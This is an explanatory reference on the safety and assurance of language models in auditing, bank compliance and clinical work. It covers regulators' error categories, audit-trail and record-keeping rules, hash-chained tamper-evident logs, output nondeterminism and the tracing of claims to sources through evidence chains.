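# Safety and assurance of language models in regulated analysis: audit trails, evidence chains and human review

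## Regulated analysis and the errors language models make in it

Regulated analysis is professional work whose conclusions a named person or firm must take responsibility for and a regulator can inspect. Examples include the audit of a company's accounts, a bank's investigation of a suspicious transaction and a doctor's diagnosis. People in all these professions now use language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. Regulators mostly allow this if the firm can show afterwards how it reached its conclusion, what evidence it used and that a competent person checked the result.

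An auditor who tests a company's revenue reads a sample of its sales contracts to check whether the company recorded the right amount in the right year. If a contract lets the customer return the goods, or gives the seller a bonus only when a target is met, the company may have recorded the revenue too early. The audit firm signs an opinion on the accounts, investors rely on that opinion, and inspectors may review the audit file a year later.

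In a bank, the work often starts with an alert from monitoring software. The software might flag an account whose owner has made nine cash deposits in a month, each just under $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report cash transactions. A compliance analyst reviews the customer's history and line of business, then either closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities, and writes down why.

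Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. For example, a doctor enters the symptoms and test results of a man with chest pain, and the software suggests acid reflux. The doctor must decide whether to accept that or rule out a heart attack first. The doctor's name goes on the record, which a licensing board or a court may read.

An error in such work is material if it is large or serious enough to change a decision that relies on the work. In a contract summary, a misspelt name is not material, but a missed refund clause may well be. Assurance is justified confidence that a conclusion is free of material error. Auditors offer *reasonable* assurance, which is high but not absolute, because they test samples, use judgement and accept some chance of missing something. Auditing standards set no percentage for it. Doctors and compliance analysts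 rarely use the term, but nobody expects them to get every diagnosis or closed alert right either.

A language model does not have to be perfect to be acceptable. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, says in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the audit as a whole still carries less risk than it would have with the alternative procedures.

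### The tools and their use

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Given some text, it calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The choice of word usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. There are so many possible inputs that no one can guarantee the exact output a user needs every time, according to Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK. He sat on the working group that contributed to the FRC's guidance, and made the point in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

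Without retrieval, a model has only what it learned in training and what the user types in. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents, such as a customer's file or the accounting standards, for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The FRC says this partly relieves the model's dependence on its training data. The passages have to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

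An agent is a system, usually built around one or more language models, that pursues a goal over several steps and has some freedom to choose them. Given the bank alert, a plain model can explain why someone might split up cash deposits, and a model with retrieval can summarise the customer's file. An agent might query the transaction database, look up the customer's employer, retrieve older records because the first batch looked odd, and draft the report to the authorities. The "human in the loop" is a person who directs, authorises or reviews such a system while it runs.

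The available figures on AI use count different things, so they can't be used to rank the professions. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. The most common was summaries of medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offered. All of these figures cover AI in general, not only language models.

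The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on 196 firms' answers to a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms used AI, and 56% of the systems they reported were generative AI, which includes language models. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. These figures cover whole firms, and a compliance department may use AI much more or much less.

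Auditors seem to have moved more slowly. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to carry out and document audit procedures, but the regulator saw only limited use of it on actual audits in the past year's inspections.

### What can go wrong

The FRC published its guidance on 30 March 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The FRC was not responding to failures it had found, so firms can learn from the guidance what kinds of error to look for, but not how often they happen.

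The guidance names five kinds of deficient output, which can all be illustrated with one hypothetical contract. A company sells a software system for £1.2 million, delivers it in December and includes two years of support. The customer may return the system for a full refund if it fails a test in February. The company's financial year ends on 31 December, and its auditor asks a model to summarise the contract and work out how much revenue belongs in that year.

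| Kind of error | What the FRC means by it | What it could look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the model has made up | The summary cites a certificate, signed on 20 December, in which the customer accepts the system. No such certificate exists. |
| Omission | The absence of information that should be there | The summary covers price, delivery and support, and leaves out the refund. |
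| Distortion | A misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implications | The summary describes the refund as available "in exceptional cases". The contract grants it after any failed test. |
| Faulty reasoning | An unsupported or illogical argument or conclusion | Every fact is right, but the summary puts the whole £1.2 million in this year because the customer has already paid. |
| Inconsistency | A contradiction within the output, or an unexplained one with earlier output | One paragraph treats the support as a separate service. The calculation below it treats the support as part of the software. |

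Some of these errors are harder to find than others. A careful reader can spot the inconsistency, and probably the bad reasoning, from the summary alone. A reviewer can catch the false certificate by asking to see it, and the distortion by looking up the clause. The omission is harder to catch because a reviewer could check every sentence of the summary against the contract and find no mistakes. To notice the missing refund, the reviewer has to read the whole contract or know enough about software sales to wonder why there is no refund clause. The same is true when a summary leaves an earlier alert out of a customer's history or a drug out of a patient's.

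The FRC attributes these errors to four underlying limitations and to the finite computing power available to a model. Models reproduce patterns in language "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic", so a passage can be fluent and wrong. What they have learned depends entirely on their training data, which may be incomplete, biased or out of date. A model of a given size can learn only so many patterns, and it spreads its attention unevenly over the material in front of it. Its context window is also finite, so it can lose details during long tasks. This explanation should be attributed to the FRC, which offers no experiments to support it, and there is dispute over whether "understanding" is the right word for what models lack. A firm can use the list of errors without settling that dispute.

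Deficient outputs can also start with the user. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, although some of it is no longer true, and the answer gives weight to the wrong things. In another, the auditor asks a tool to rate a company's internal controls (the checks it runs on its own bookkeeping) one at a time and then add up the ratings. The auditor doesn't ask about weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall rating may be too favourable.

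Each step an agent takes builds on the results of the one before, so a small early error can grow, which the FRC calls amplification. An agent on a long job may also repeatedly condense its instructions to save space in the context window. The goal can shift a little each time, so the agent may end up doing a slightly different task from the one the auditor set.

The FRC's three categories of risk include the misuse of sound output as well as deficient output. In its hypothetical example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and doesn't look for other obligations, for which the company may have needed to make a provision. A doctor who treats a list of likely diagnoses as complete makes the same mistake.

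The other category is methods that breach professional standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. Suppose a tool examines every transaction in a year, where auditors used to test a sample. The tool covers more transactions, but its evidence about each one may be less conclusive than a person's test would have been. If the firm's manual overstates what the new procedure proves, every audit that follows the manual may rest on too little evidence, and no one will discover this by reviewing a single output.

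Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board at ICAEW, finds misuse the hardest of these for firms to deal with, since staff need training in when to distrust a tool that always sounds confident. He was disappointed that the FRC had left automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, to a single paragraph. That is a little unfair because the FRC mentions the term in several other places in the guidance, though in most of them it does little more than remind reviewers to be aware of it.

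### The argument behind the rules

The rules for auditors, banks and clinicians come from different bodies and use different words, but most of them seem to rest on the same argument for why meeting their requirements is enough. No regulator states this argument in the form below, which is reconstructed from what the rules require.

1. An outsider can reconstruct the work.
2. An outsider can trace its claims to evidence.
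3. A competent reviewer who has both the record and the evidence will find material errors.
4. Whoever signs has the means and the motive to check.

Therefore model-assisted work is as trustworthy as the profession's ordinary work.

Reconstruction requires an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what was done, by whom or by which system, and with which inputs. Tracing requires an evidence chain, the links from a claim in the finished work back to the source material that supports it. A firm can supply much of both with software, but neither makes a conclusion correct. If the model left out the refund clause, even a flawless audit trail would only record how the omission happened.

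What is supposed to turn records into assurance is the reviewer, and here the argument makes a factual claim about people. Human review is a person's check of a particular output before anyone uses it. Its success has a natural measure, the detection rate, which is the share of erroneous outputs that the reviewer identifies as erroneous. What the client or patient cares about is the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review. If reviewers correct whatever they find and spoil nothing that was right, then

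residual error rate = share of outputs wrong before review × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a model gets 10% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors. Then 3% of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better model gets only 4% wrong, but reviewers catch just 25% of the errors because they have come to trust it, 3% of outputs are again wrong after review. These numbers are made up, but they show why the reviewers' detection rate matters even when models improve. Without that rate, an inspector learns little from being told that a competent person reviewed the output.

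A firm can also work on the other factor through validation, which means testing a tool for a stated use before relying on it (the FRC calls this certification). Under the FRC's guidance, a firm that has tested a tool thoroughly may review its outputs less. In the FRC's contract-review example, nobody checks the tool's classifications contract by contract. A firm that reduces review in this way has to rely partly on a claim about its tests, as well as on the claim about its reviewers.

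The accountability of whoever signs an analysis is partly a matter of law. The FRC said in its announcement that "the human auditor is always accountable", whatever tool the firm used. This gives auditors a reason to check a model's output, but they also need time, access to the sources and enough expertise to disagree with a fluent answer. The reason to check is less clear in medicine, because doctors want to know who would be responsible for an error. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other action.

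The conclusion compares model-assisted work with the profession's ordinary work, which is often deficient itself. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) compiled its *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026) from inspections of the six largest audit networks, with contributions from audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions. The regulators reported at least one finding in 35% of the audits they inspected. IFIAR defines a finding as a significant deficiency in meeting auditing standards, so an audit can have one even if the accounts were correct. A proper test of the conclusion would require knowing how often ordinary audits miss a material error, which the 35% does not measure.

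## Audit trails: what must be recorded about a model-assisted conclusion

The argument starts from the claim that an outsider can reconstruct the work. In the earlier example of the £1.2 million software contract, an inspector might want to know, a year after the audit, why the auditor accepted £1.1 million of revenue. A model had summarised the contract and proposed the full £1.2 million. A senior auditor deducted £100,000 because the price included two years of support that the company had not yet provided. The partner in charge approved the rest. Nobody noticed that the summary had left out the customer's right to a refund. Because of that right, the company should perhaps have recorded no revenue for the system until the test in February.

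An audit trail should let the inspector follow these steps in order. Firms keep several other records that look similar but serve a different purpose.

Engineers keep technical logs to run software. A log might show that user 4417 sent a request at 10:02 and received an answer nine seconds later without an error. An engineer can use that to find a fault, but the inspector learns nothing about the contract unless the log also includes the text of the request and the answer.

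A working paper is the auditor's own account of what she tested, found and concluded. An audit trail is a sequence of events, most of which software can record as they happen. An inspector needs the trail to see, for example, that a senior auditor changed a figure at 11:40, and the working paper to learn why.

An explanation is an account of why the model gave its answer. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) allows an explanation to be approximate, or constructed afterwards, if it helps users understand how the inputs influenced the output. A firm can store explanations in the trail, including the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The record proves that the model produced the text, but not that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

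### Following one conclusion

The table lists the records the firm would have to keep for the software contract. The list combines records mentioned in various rules with those an inspector would need in practice, and no single regulator requires all of them.

| What to keep | In the example | What the inspector can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source files and their fingerprints | The signed contract, and a short code calculated from the file | Whether the model worked from the same contract that the company later produced |
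| Prompt and its version | The firm's standard summary prompt, version 12, and anything the auditor added | Whether anyone asked the model about refunds |
| Model version and settings | The exact dated version, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer | Whether the firm had approved that version |
| Retrieved passages | The nine passages that the search system passed to the model | Whether the refund clause ever reached the model |
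| Tool calls | The sum that the model sent to a calculator, and the result | Whether a wrong figure came from the arithmetic or from the inputs |
| Output | The full summary and the proposed £1.2 million, unedited | What the reviewer had to work with |
| Human edits | The change to £1.1 million and the reason for it | What the reviewer caught |
| Sign-off and time | The names of the senior auditor and the partner, and when each approved | Who is accountable, and in what order things happened |

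The audit trail should include the retrieved passages, even though they take up space and are rarely read, because without them nobody can tell whether an omission came from the search system or the model. Suppose the model's answer leaves out the refund in clause 14. If the search system returned nothing after clause 9, the model never received the refund clause, and the firm needs to fix its search. If clause 14 was among the passages, the model omitted it, and the firm needs a different prompt or a different model.

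Some providers offer a general model name that always points to their newest model, so an audit trail that records only this name doesn't identify which model produced the output.

Keeping everything forever has drawbacks. A full trail of a diagnosis or a bank investigation contains the patient's or customer's most sensitive data, so the firm has to protect the trail as carefully as the original file. The FRC also warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit itself.

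### What auditors must keep

National regulators issue their own editions of ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), the record must let an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" understand the procedures, the evidence and the significant judgements. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition, has the same test. An experienced auditor is defined as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the relevant law and the client's industry. The definition does not include knowledge of AI, so the team has to describe the model's part in the work in terms that an ordinary auditor can follow.

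The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, uses nearly the same test. Under its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, the experienced auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. ISA 230 requires a record of the extent of the review as well, though not every working paper needs to show evidence of review. Under both standards, the auditor's spoken explanation is not sufficient support on its own.

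Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must keep any information they identified on a significant issue that contradicts their final view. Under ISA 230, they must document how they dealt with such information, but the FRC edition lets them discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking.

This matters more with a language model because producing another draft takes almost no effort. Suppose the auditor runs the summary three times. The second version mentions the refund, but she files the third because it reads best. If she noticed the refund, the American standard seems to require her to keep the second version. Under ISA 230 she could call it a superseded draft, although she would still have to document how she dealt with the contradiction. The FRC lets the team use its professional judgement to decide whether to document the key aspects of every run or only those of the last.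 That seems too lenient when the runs differ on something material, since the difference is a good reason to go back to the contract.

The American rule on contracts creates a similar risk. Auditors who inspect a significant contract should file either a copy or an abstract of it, and a firm might file the model's summary as the abstract. If the summary omits the refund and the firm keeps no copy of the contract, the inspector cannot find the omission from the file.

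The FRC divides the record of an AI tool between the audit file and the firm's central records. The audit file covers the tool's use in that audit: a brief description of the tool, its version, any changes to its configuration, the data or prompts the team entered, why the tool suited the task and how the team used the output. Information that applies to all audits goes in the central records, such as how the firm tested the tool, why it chose the model, what training it gave staff and when it approved and retired each version. The more widely the firm uses a tool, the more it can record centrally. If the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the team need not record the version number in the audit file. To identify the version, an inspector would have to look up the date of the work in the central history.

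The PCAOB also lets firms keep records of some matters centrally, such as staff training and independence, if the audit file refers to them. Anything specific to one audit has to be in that audit's file.

The division makes sense because it avoids copying the same test results into a thousand files, but some information can end up in neither place. In one of the FRC's hypothetical examples, a tool scores all of a company's contracts for risk and the auditor tests those above a threshold. The auditor records which contracts the tool selected and which signs of risk they showed, but the example doesn't tell the auditor to record anything about the contracts the tool passed over. The tool may have passed over a contract because it missed a refund clause. It notes whether each contract contains terms such as "refund", but an inspector can use those notes only if the firm has kept them.

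The FRC also allows lighter documentation in some cases. A tool that only drafts working papers, or answers questions about the firm's methods, may need no entry on the audit file. If a team uses a model for research and checks all of its output against the cited sources, the FRC thinks it may be appropriate to record less about the tool. Recording less is reasonable when the concern is hallucinations, but less so for omissions, because a team can check every statement in a summary and still not learn what the summary left out.

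American auditors must keep the audit file for seven years. They have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the file, down from 45 according to the Federal Register (2024). After that they may not delete anything, and each addition must include a date, a name and a reason. An audit takes months, so if the supplier of a tool deletes conversations after, say, 30 days, the team has to save its prompts and outputs as it works.

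### Brokers, banks and drug makers

American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, must keep their business communications for at least three years under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. A chatbot's message to a customer is clearly a communication, but the rule doesn't mention prompts, and it is less clear whether a question that an analyst types into a model for her own use counts as one. Since the Commission amended the rule in 2022, firms have been able to keep these records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion and allow the firm to re-create the original record.

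The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises these firms, is more specific about AI. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version they used and when. These suggestions create no new legal duty.

American banks must keep each suspicious activity report they file, and its supporting documents, for five years. That duty doesn't by itself cover an alert that an analyst closed on a model's advice, although a wrongly closed alert is the error an inspector would most want to reconstruct.

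Drug makers have had detailed rules on electronic audit trails since 1997. Under 21 CFR Part 11, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation, the computer must record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and the earlier version must remain legible. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, for example "reviewed" or "approved". Other professions could usefully copy the requirement to state what a signature means. In the software example, the partner's signature might mean that she read the contract, that she read the summary, or only that she saw the senior auditor's name on it.

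### The EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

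These rules would not produce the trail in the table above. Article 12 lists detailed log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it states the logs' purpose but doesn't list prompts, retrieved passages or outputs. Unless another law required longer retention, a deployer could also delete its logs after six months and have nothing to show an inspector who came after a year.

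*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the language model inside a tool may well count as a significant change. For products under Annex I, the Commission may limit some of the duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, where the product's own safety law protects people equally well.

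Most of the work this reference covers falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list in Annex III as exhaustive, and auditing company accounts is not on it. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but that entry does not cover systems that assess only companies.

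According to the draft, systems that look for money laundering are also outside this high-risk category, unless they are meant to assess creditworthiness as well. A tool that investigates the nine cash deposits is therefore not high-risk on that ground, but it may be if it is also designed to feed its findings into the customer's credit score.

AI medical devices in Class IIa or above are high-risk because an outside body has to assess them, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification Guidelines*, an industry guide. Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, generally are not. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can fall under both the medical device rules and Annex III, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out, and must then meet both sets of requirements. A general chatbot that a doctor happens to consult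 would probably not be high-risk, since classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system.

The European Commission states that a firm can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The reviewer can matter indirectly if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. In one example from the Commission's draft, a tool summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The tool is exempt because it only summarises, and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

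All of this could still change. The European Commission published the draft in May 2026 and has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### How to tell whether someone has changed the log

A record is of little use if the people it describes can change it without being noticed. Firms can restrict access, but whoever administers the system could still change an entry. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent one.

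The method relies on a hash, the "fingerprint" in the table above, which is a short code calculated from a text or file of any length. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the contract produces a completely different code, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash calculated from its own content together with the hash of the entry before it:

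hash of this entry = H(hash of previous entry, content of this entry)

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the revenue figure in thousands of pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 0.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model proposes £1,200,000 | 7 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 200 |
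| 2 | Senior auditor changes it to £1,100,000 | 7 × 200 + 1,100 = 2,500 | 500 |
| 3 | Partner signs off on £1,100,000 | 7 × 500 + 1,100 = 4,600 | 600 |

Now suppose someone changes entry 1 to £1,100,000 to hide that the model got the figure wrong. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 100 for that entry, but the log has 200. If the forger replaces the 200 with 100, the second entry no longer fits, because 7 × 100 + 1,100 = 1,800, which gives a hash of 800, and the log has 500. Deleting the second entry doesn't work either, because the third would then follow the first, and its hash would have to be 500, not 600.

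The forger can, however, recalculate every hash, giving a consistent false log with hashes of 100, 800 and 700. The only way to detect this is to compare the log's final hash with a copy of the original, 600, that the forger could not reach. The firm might send that number every evening to a time-stamping service or another outside party. There is little reason not to, because the number reveals nothing about the client. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect the removal of the last entry, the partner's sign-off. The first two entries would still be consistent, so only a person who knows that the chain should end in 600 would notice.

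The toy function keeps only three digits, so a forger could change £1,100,000 in the second entry to £2,100,000 and get the same hash. Real hash functions are designed to avoid this weakness.

Even a good hash function can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If an auditor gets a summary from a chatbot on her own phone and pastes it into the file as her own work, the log will list her as the author, and the hash chain will preserve that false entry. Nor can the hashes reveal that the software recorded the wrong model version or failed to record a tool call. A firm can reduce these risks by having the software capture events automatically and by blocking tools it hasn't approved.

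The rules described above require a result and leave the method to the firm. The PCAOB, for example, bans deleting anything from a finished file, but none of the rules requires a hash chain. Whether a court would accept a hash-chained log as evidence is a question for liability law.

### Reconstructing an analysis and running it again

Reconstructing an analysis means establishing what happened, while rerunning it means giving the same inputs to the same system and checking the output. Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor must be able to understand the work from the documentation. That requires only reconstruction, which matters because an exact rerun is often impossible.

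One reason is that a model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Identical prompts can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely word.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and if it adds another 0.4 it gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. Usually the effect is too small to matter. But if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that word then affects everything the model writes after it.

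In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

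An auditor wouldn't care if a model answered "Queens" in one run and "New York City" in another, but differences on financial tasks could matter more. Two studies from 2025 measured them. In *LLM Output Drift*, Raffi Khatchadourian and Rolando Franco tested five models on tasks such as writing database queries and answering questions from company filings. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while only 12.5% of outputs from the much larger gpt-oss-120b were consistent. With 16 runs per condition, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. When a little randomness was added, the database queries stayed stable but the answers drawn from documents varied.

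In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Julian Wang and Victor Wang ran a range of finance and accounting tasks 50 times each on three OpenAI models. The models were almost perfectly consistent when they sorted texts into two categories or judged whether the tone was positive, but less consistent on more complex tasks. The more advanced models were not always more consistent. Combining three to five runs made the results much more consistent.

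Providers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The rounding problem comes from the software and hardware that run a model, so a more capable model doesn't remove it. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it leaves out the refund clause every time.

A model is sometimes withdrawn while auditors must still keep records of work done with it. Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and withdrew it from its own developer service a year later. An American auditor who used it must keep the audit file for about six years after the withdrawal. An inspector can still read the prompt and the output, but can't send the prompt to the same model. A firm that needs to rerun old work could use a model whose files it can download and keep. It would also have to preserve the surrounding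 software, the settings and the document collection as they were when the work was done, and probably the same type of hardware.

The FRC allows for tools that change continuously and have no version numbers. A firm that buys one should document how it ensures the tool remains fit for purpose. The FRC also suggests that firms control when updates reach their tools, and consider retesting a tool when an update materially alters its performance.

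European drug regulators have proposed much stricter limits. Under the draft of Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, critical applications could use only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. The draft rules out language models for such work but would allow them in less critical work if qualified staff made sure that the outputs were suitable. Requiring identical outputs makes sense for a machine that inspects tablets, where the same picture should always lead to the same decision. It would be harder to justify for contract summaries, since two human auditors would also word them differently.

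A rerun can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the original. If the inspector runs the contract through the same tool twenty times and the refund is missing from every summary, the firm has a systematic problem. If it is missing from only two, the auditor was unlucky, and a second run might have caught the omission. But a rerun that includes the refund doesn't prove that someone tampered with the log, and one that leaves it out doesn't prove that the original conclusion was right.

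### A complete record of a wrong conclusion

The revenue figure for the software contract can be wrong even if the firm's records contain everything in the table, the hashes match the outside copy, and an experienced auditor can easily understand what the team did.

An inspector who reads only the trail would see a model's draft, a sensible correction and two signatures. The review would appear to have worked, especially since the £100,000 correction shows that the senior auditor was paying attention. To find the mistake, the inspector would have to look beyond the trail, just as the senior auditor needed to look beyond the summary, and the trail doesn't make that easier.

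Once someone has found the mistake, the trail helps to trace its cause and find others like it. The inspector can check whether clause 14 was among the retrieved passages, which shows whether the search or the model was at fault. If the system also records who opens which file, she can see whether the senior auditor ever opened the contract. The firm can search its trails for every other contract summarised with the same prompt and model version, and check those for missing refunds. Without the trails, it would have to guess which of its other audits contain the same mistake, or recheck them all.

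## Evidence chains: tracing each claim to a source that supports it

An evidence chain links each claim in the finished work to the source material behind it. An audit trail can show that a model summarised a contract and that two people approved the summary, but an inspector has to compare the summary with the contract to check that it is right. If the file holds several hundred documents, she can use the evidence chain to find the right one. A list of sources at the end of a report isn't enough, because it doesn't show which source supports which claim.

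Whether a chain holds depends on four questions, which apply to every claim:

- Existence: does the source exist?
- Accuracy: does the source contain what the writer attributes to it?
- Support: does that content support the claim?
- Completeness: did the writer consider material that contradicts the claim, or that is missing from the account?

Researchers have proposed similar tests. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, tests whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. It has no separate test for missing material. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), on AI systems that write research reports, comes closer to covering this because it calls for links that show where sources contradict each other.

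### One sentence with four faults

This example is invented. A bank's monitoring software has flagged the customer with the nine cash deposits, and a model drafts the report to the authorities. One sentence reads:

"In March the customer made nine cash deposits of just under $10,000, $86,400 in total, more than double his restaurant's usual monthly cash takings."

The draft cites the nine transaction records (T1 to T9) for this sentence, along with the customer's profile, which gives the restaurant's cash takings as $40,000 a month. Each row of the table contains one deliberate fault, and the rest of the sentence is assumed to be correct.

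| Question | Planted fault | How the analyst could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The bank has no record T9. The customer made eight deposits, and the model added a ninth. | Look up T9. |
| Accuracy | T4 exists, but the customer paid in a cheque, not cash. | Open T4 and check the type of deposit. |
| Support | The profile does give takings of $40,000 a month, but the figure dates from 2021, when the restaurant opened only at weekends. | Check the date and ask whether the figure still applies. |
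| Completeness | The draft leaves out a branch manager's note from February. According to the note, the restaurant's insurer covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, so the owner banks his takings before they reach that amount. | Search the rest of the customer's file for an innocent explanation. |

Software alone could catch the missing T9 and the cheque, because it only has to compare the sentence with the bank's records. The old profile takes more judgement, because the figure does appear there and the analyst has to decide whether a number from 2021 still describes the business. In all three cases, though, the citation takes her to the right document.

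All ten citations are correct, but the analyst could open every one without learning that the manager's note exists, because citations point only to sources the writer used. The note might not clear the customer, who could have made up the insurance limit, but the analyst should know about it before she reports him. A model can also err in the customer's favour, for example by recommending that the bank close the alert because of the insurance limit without mentioning a second account with the same pattern of deposits.

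Citations help an analyst a little in checking a draft for omissions if she knows what else is in the file. If the file holds 14 documents and the draft cites 10, she can read the other 4. With 4,000 documents, she has to rely on a search, which may miss the same things the model missed.

Showing that a source supports a claim is especially demanding in law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority is real and applies in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and before the right court. It also argues that evaluators should consider the authorities an answer omits as well as those it cites.

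### How systems build the links

In one of the FRC's hypothetical examples, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor spot risks. It splits the minutes into passages and gives each a stable identifier. The tool then prompts the model to include only what is in the minutes and to cite the passage behind each part of the summary. An auditor who reads that the board discussed closing a factory can go straight to, say, passage 14 of the June minutes.

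The identifier has to be stable because search rankings change. A passage might rank third today and ninth tomorrow, so a citation to "result 3" would soon lead to the wrong text. The firm also has to decide how long the passages should be. Short ones are quick to check, but a passage may end just before the sentence that contains an exception. In the software contract, a citation to the payment clause would be accurate but misleading if the refund is in a different clause.

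The FRC expects a model to make up less if it has to cite a source for everything it writes. That is plausible, but the FRC gives no measurements to support this.

Once each claim is linked to a source, an ordinary program can confirm that the cited passage exists and that a quotation appears in it word for word. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is harder, and developers use a second language model for this. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues built one such checker, SourceCheckup, for medical answers. It uses GPT-4 to split an answer into separate statements, downloads every web page the answer cites, and asks GPT-4 whether each page supports each statement. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it.

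To test the checker, three doctors judged 284 of these pairs. SourceCheckup agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. A firm could reasonably use such a checker to decide what a person should review first. But because it disagreed with the majority on about one pair in eight, it would be risky to accept its judgment on a diagnosis without human review.

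Some systems also revise answers after checking them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that compares each fact in an answer with passages from medical guidelines. The method improved smaller models the most.

Automatic checkers, like the citations they check, don't show what an answer has left out. The one in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) looks for five faults: an invented source, a real source that the answer misrepresents, an irrelevant source, a reference too vague to locate, and a wrong identifier. It doesn't look for sources that the answer should have cited but didn't. In the FRC's example, the auditor has to read the board minutes herself, rather than rely on links, to confirm that the summary is complete, and the tool only helps her focus that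 reading.

### How often the source doesn't exist

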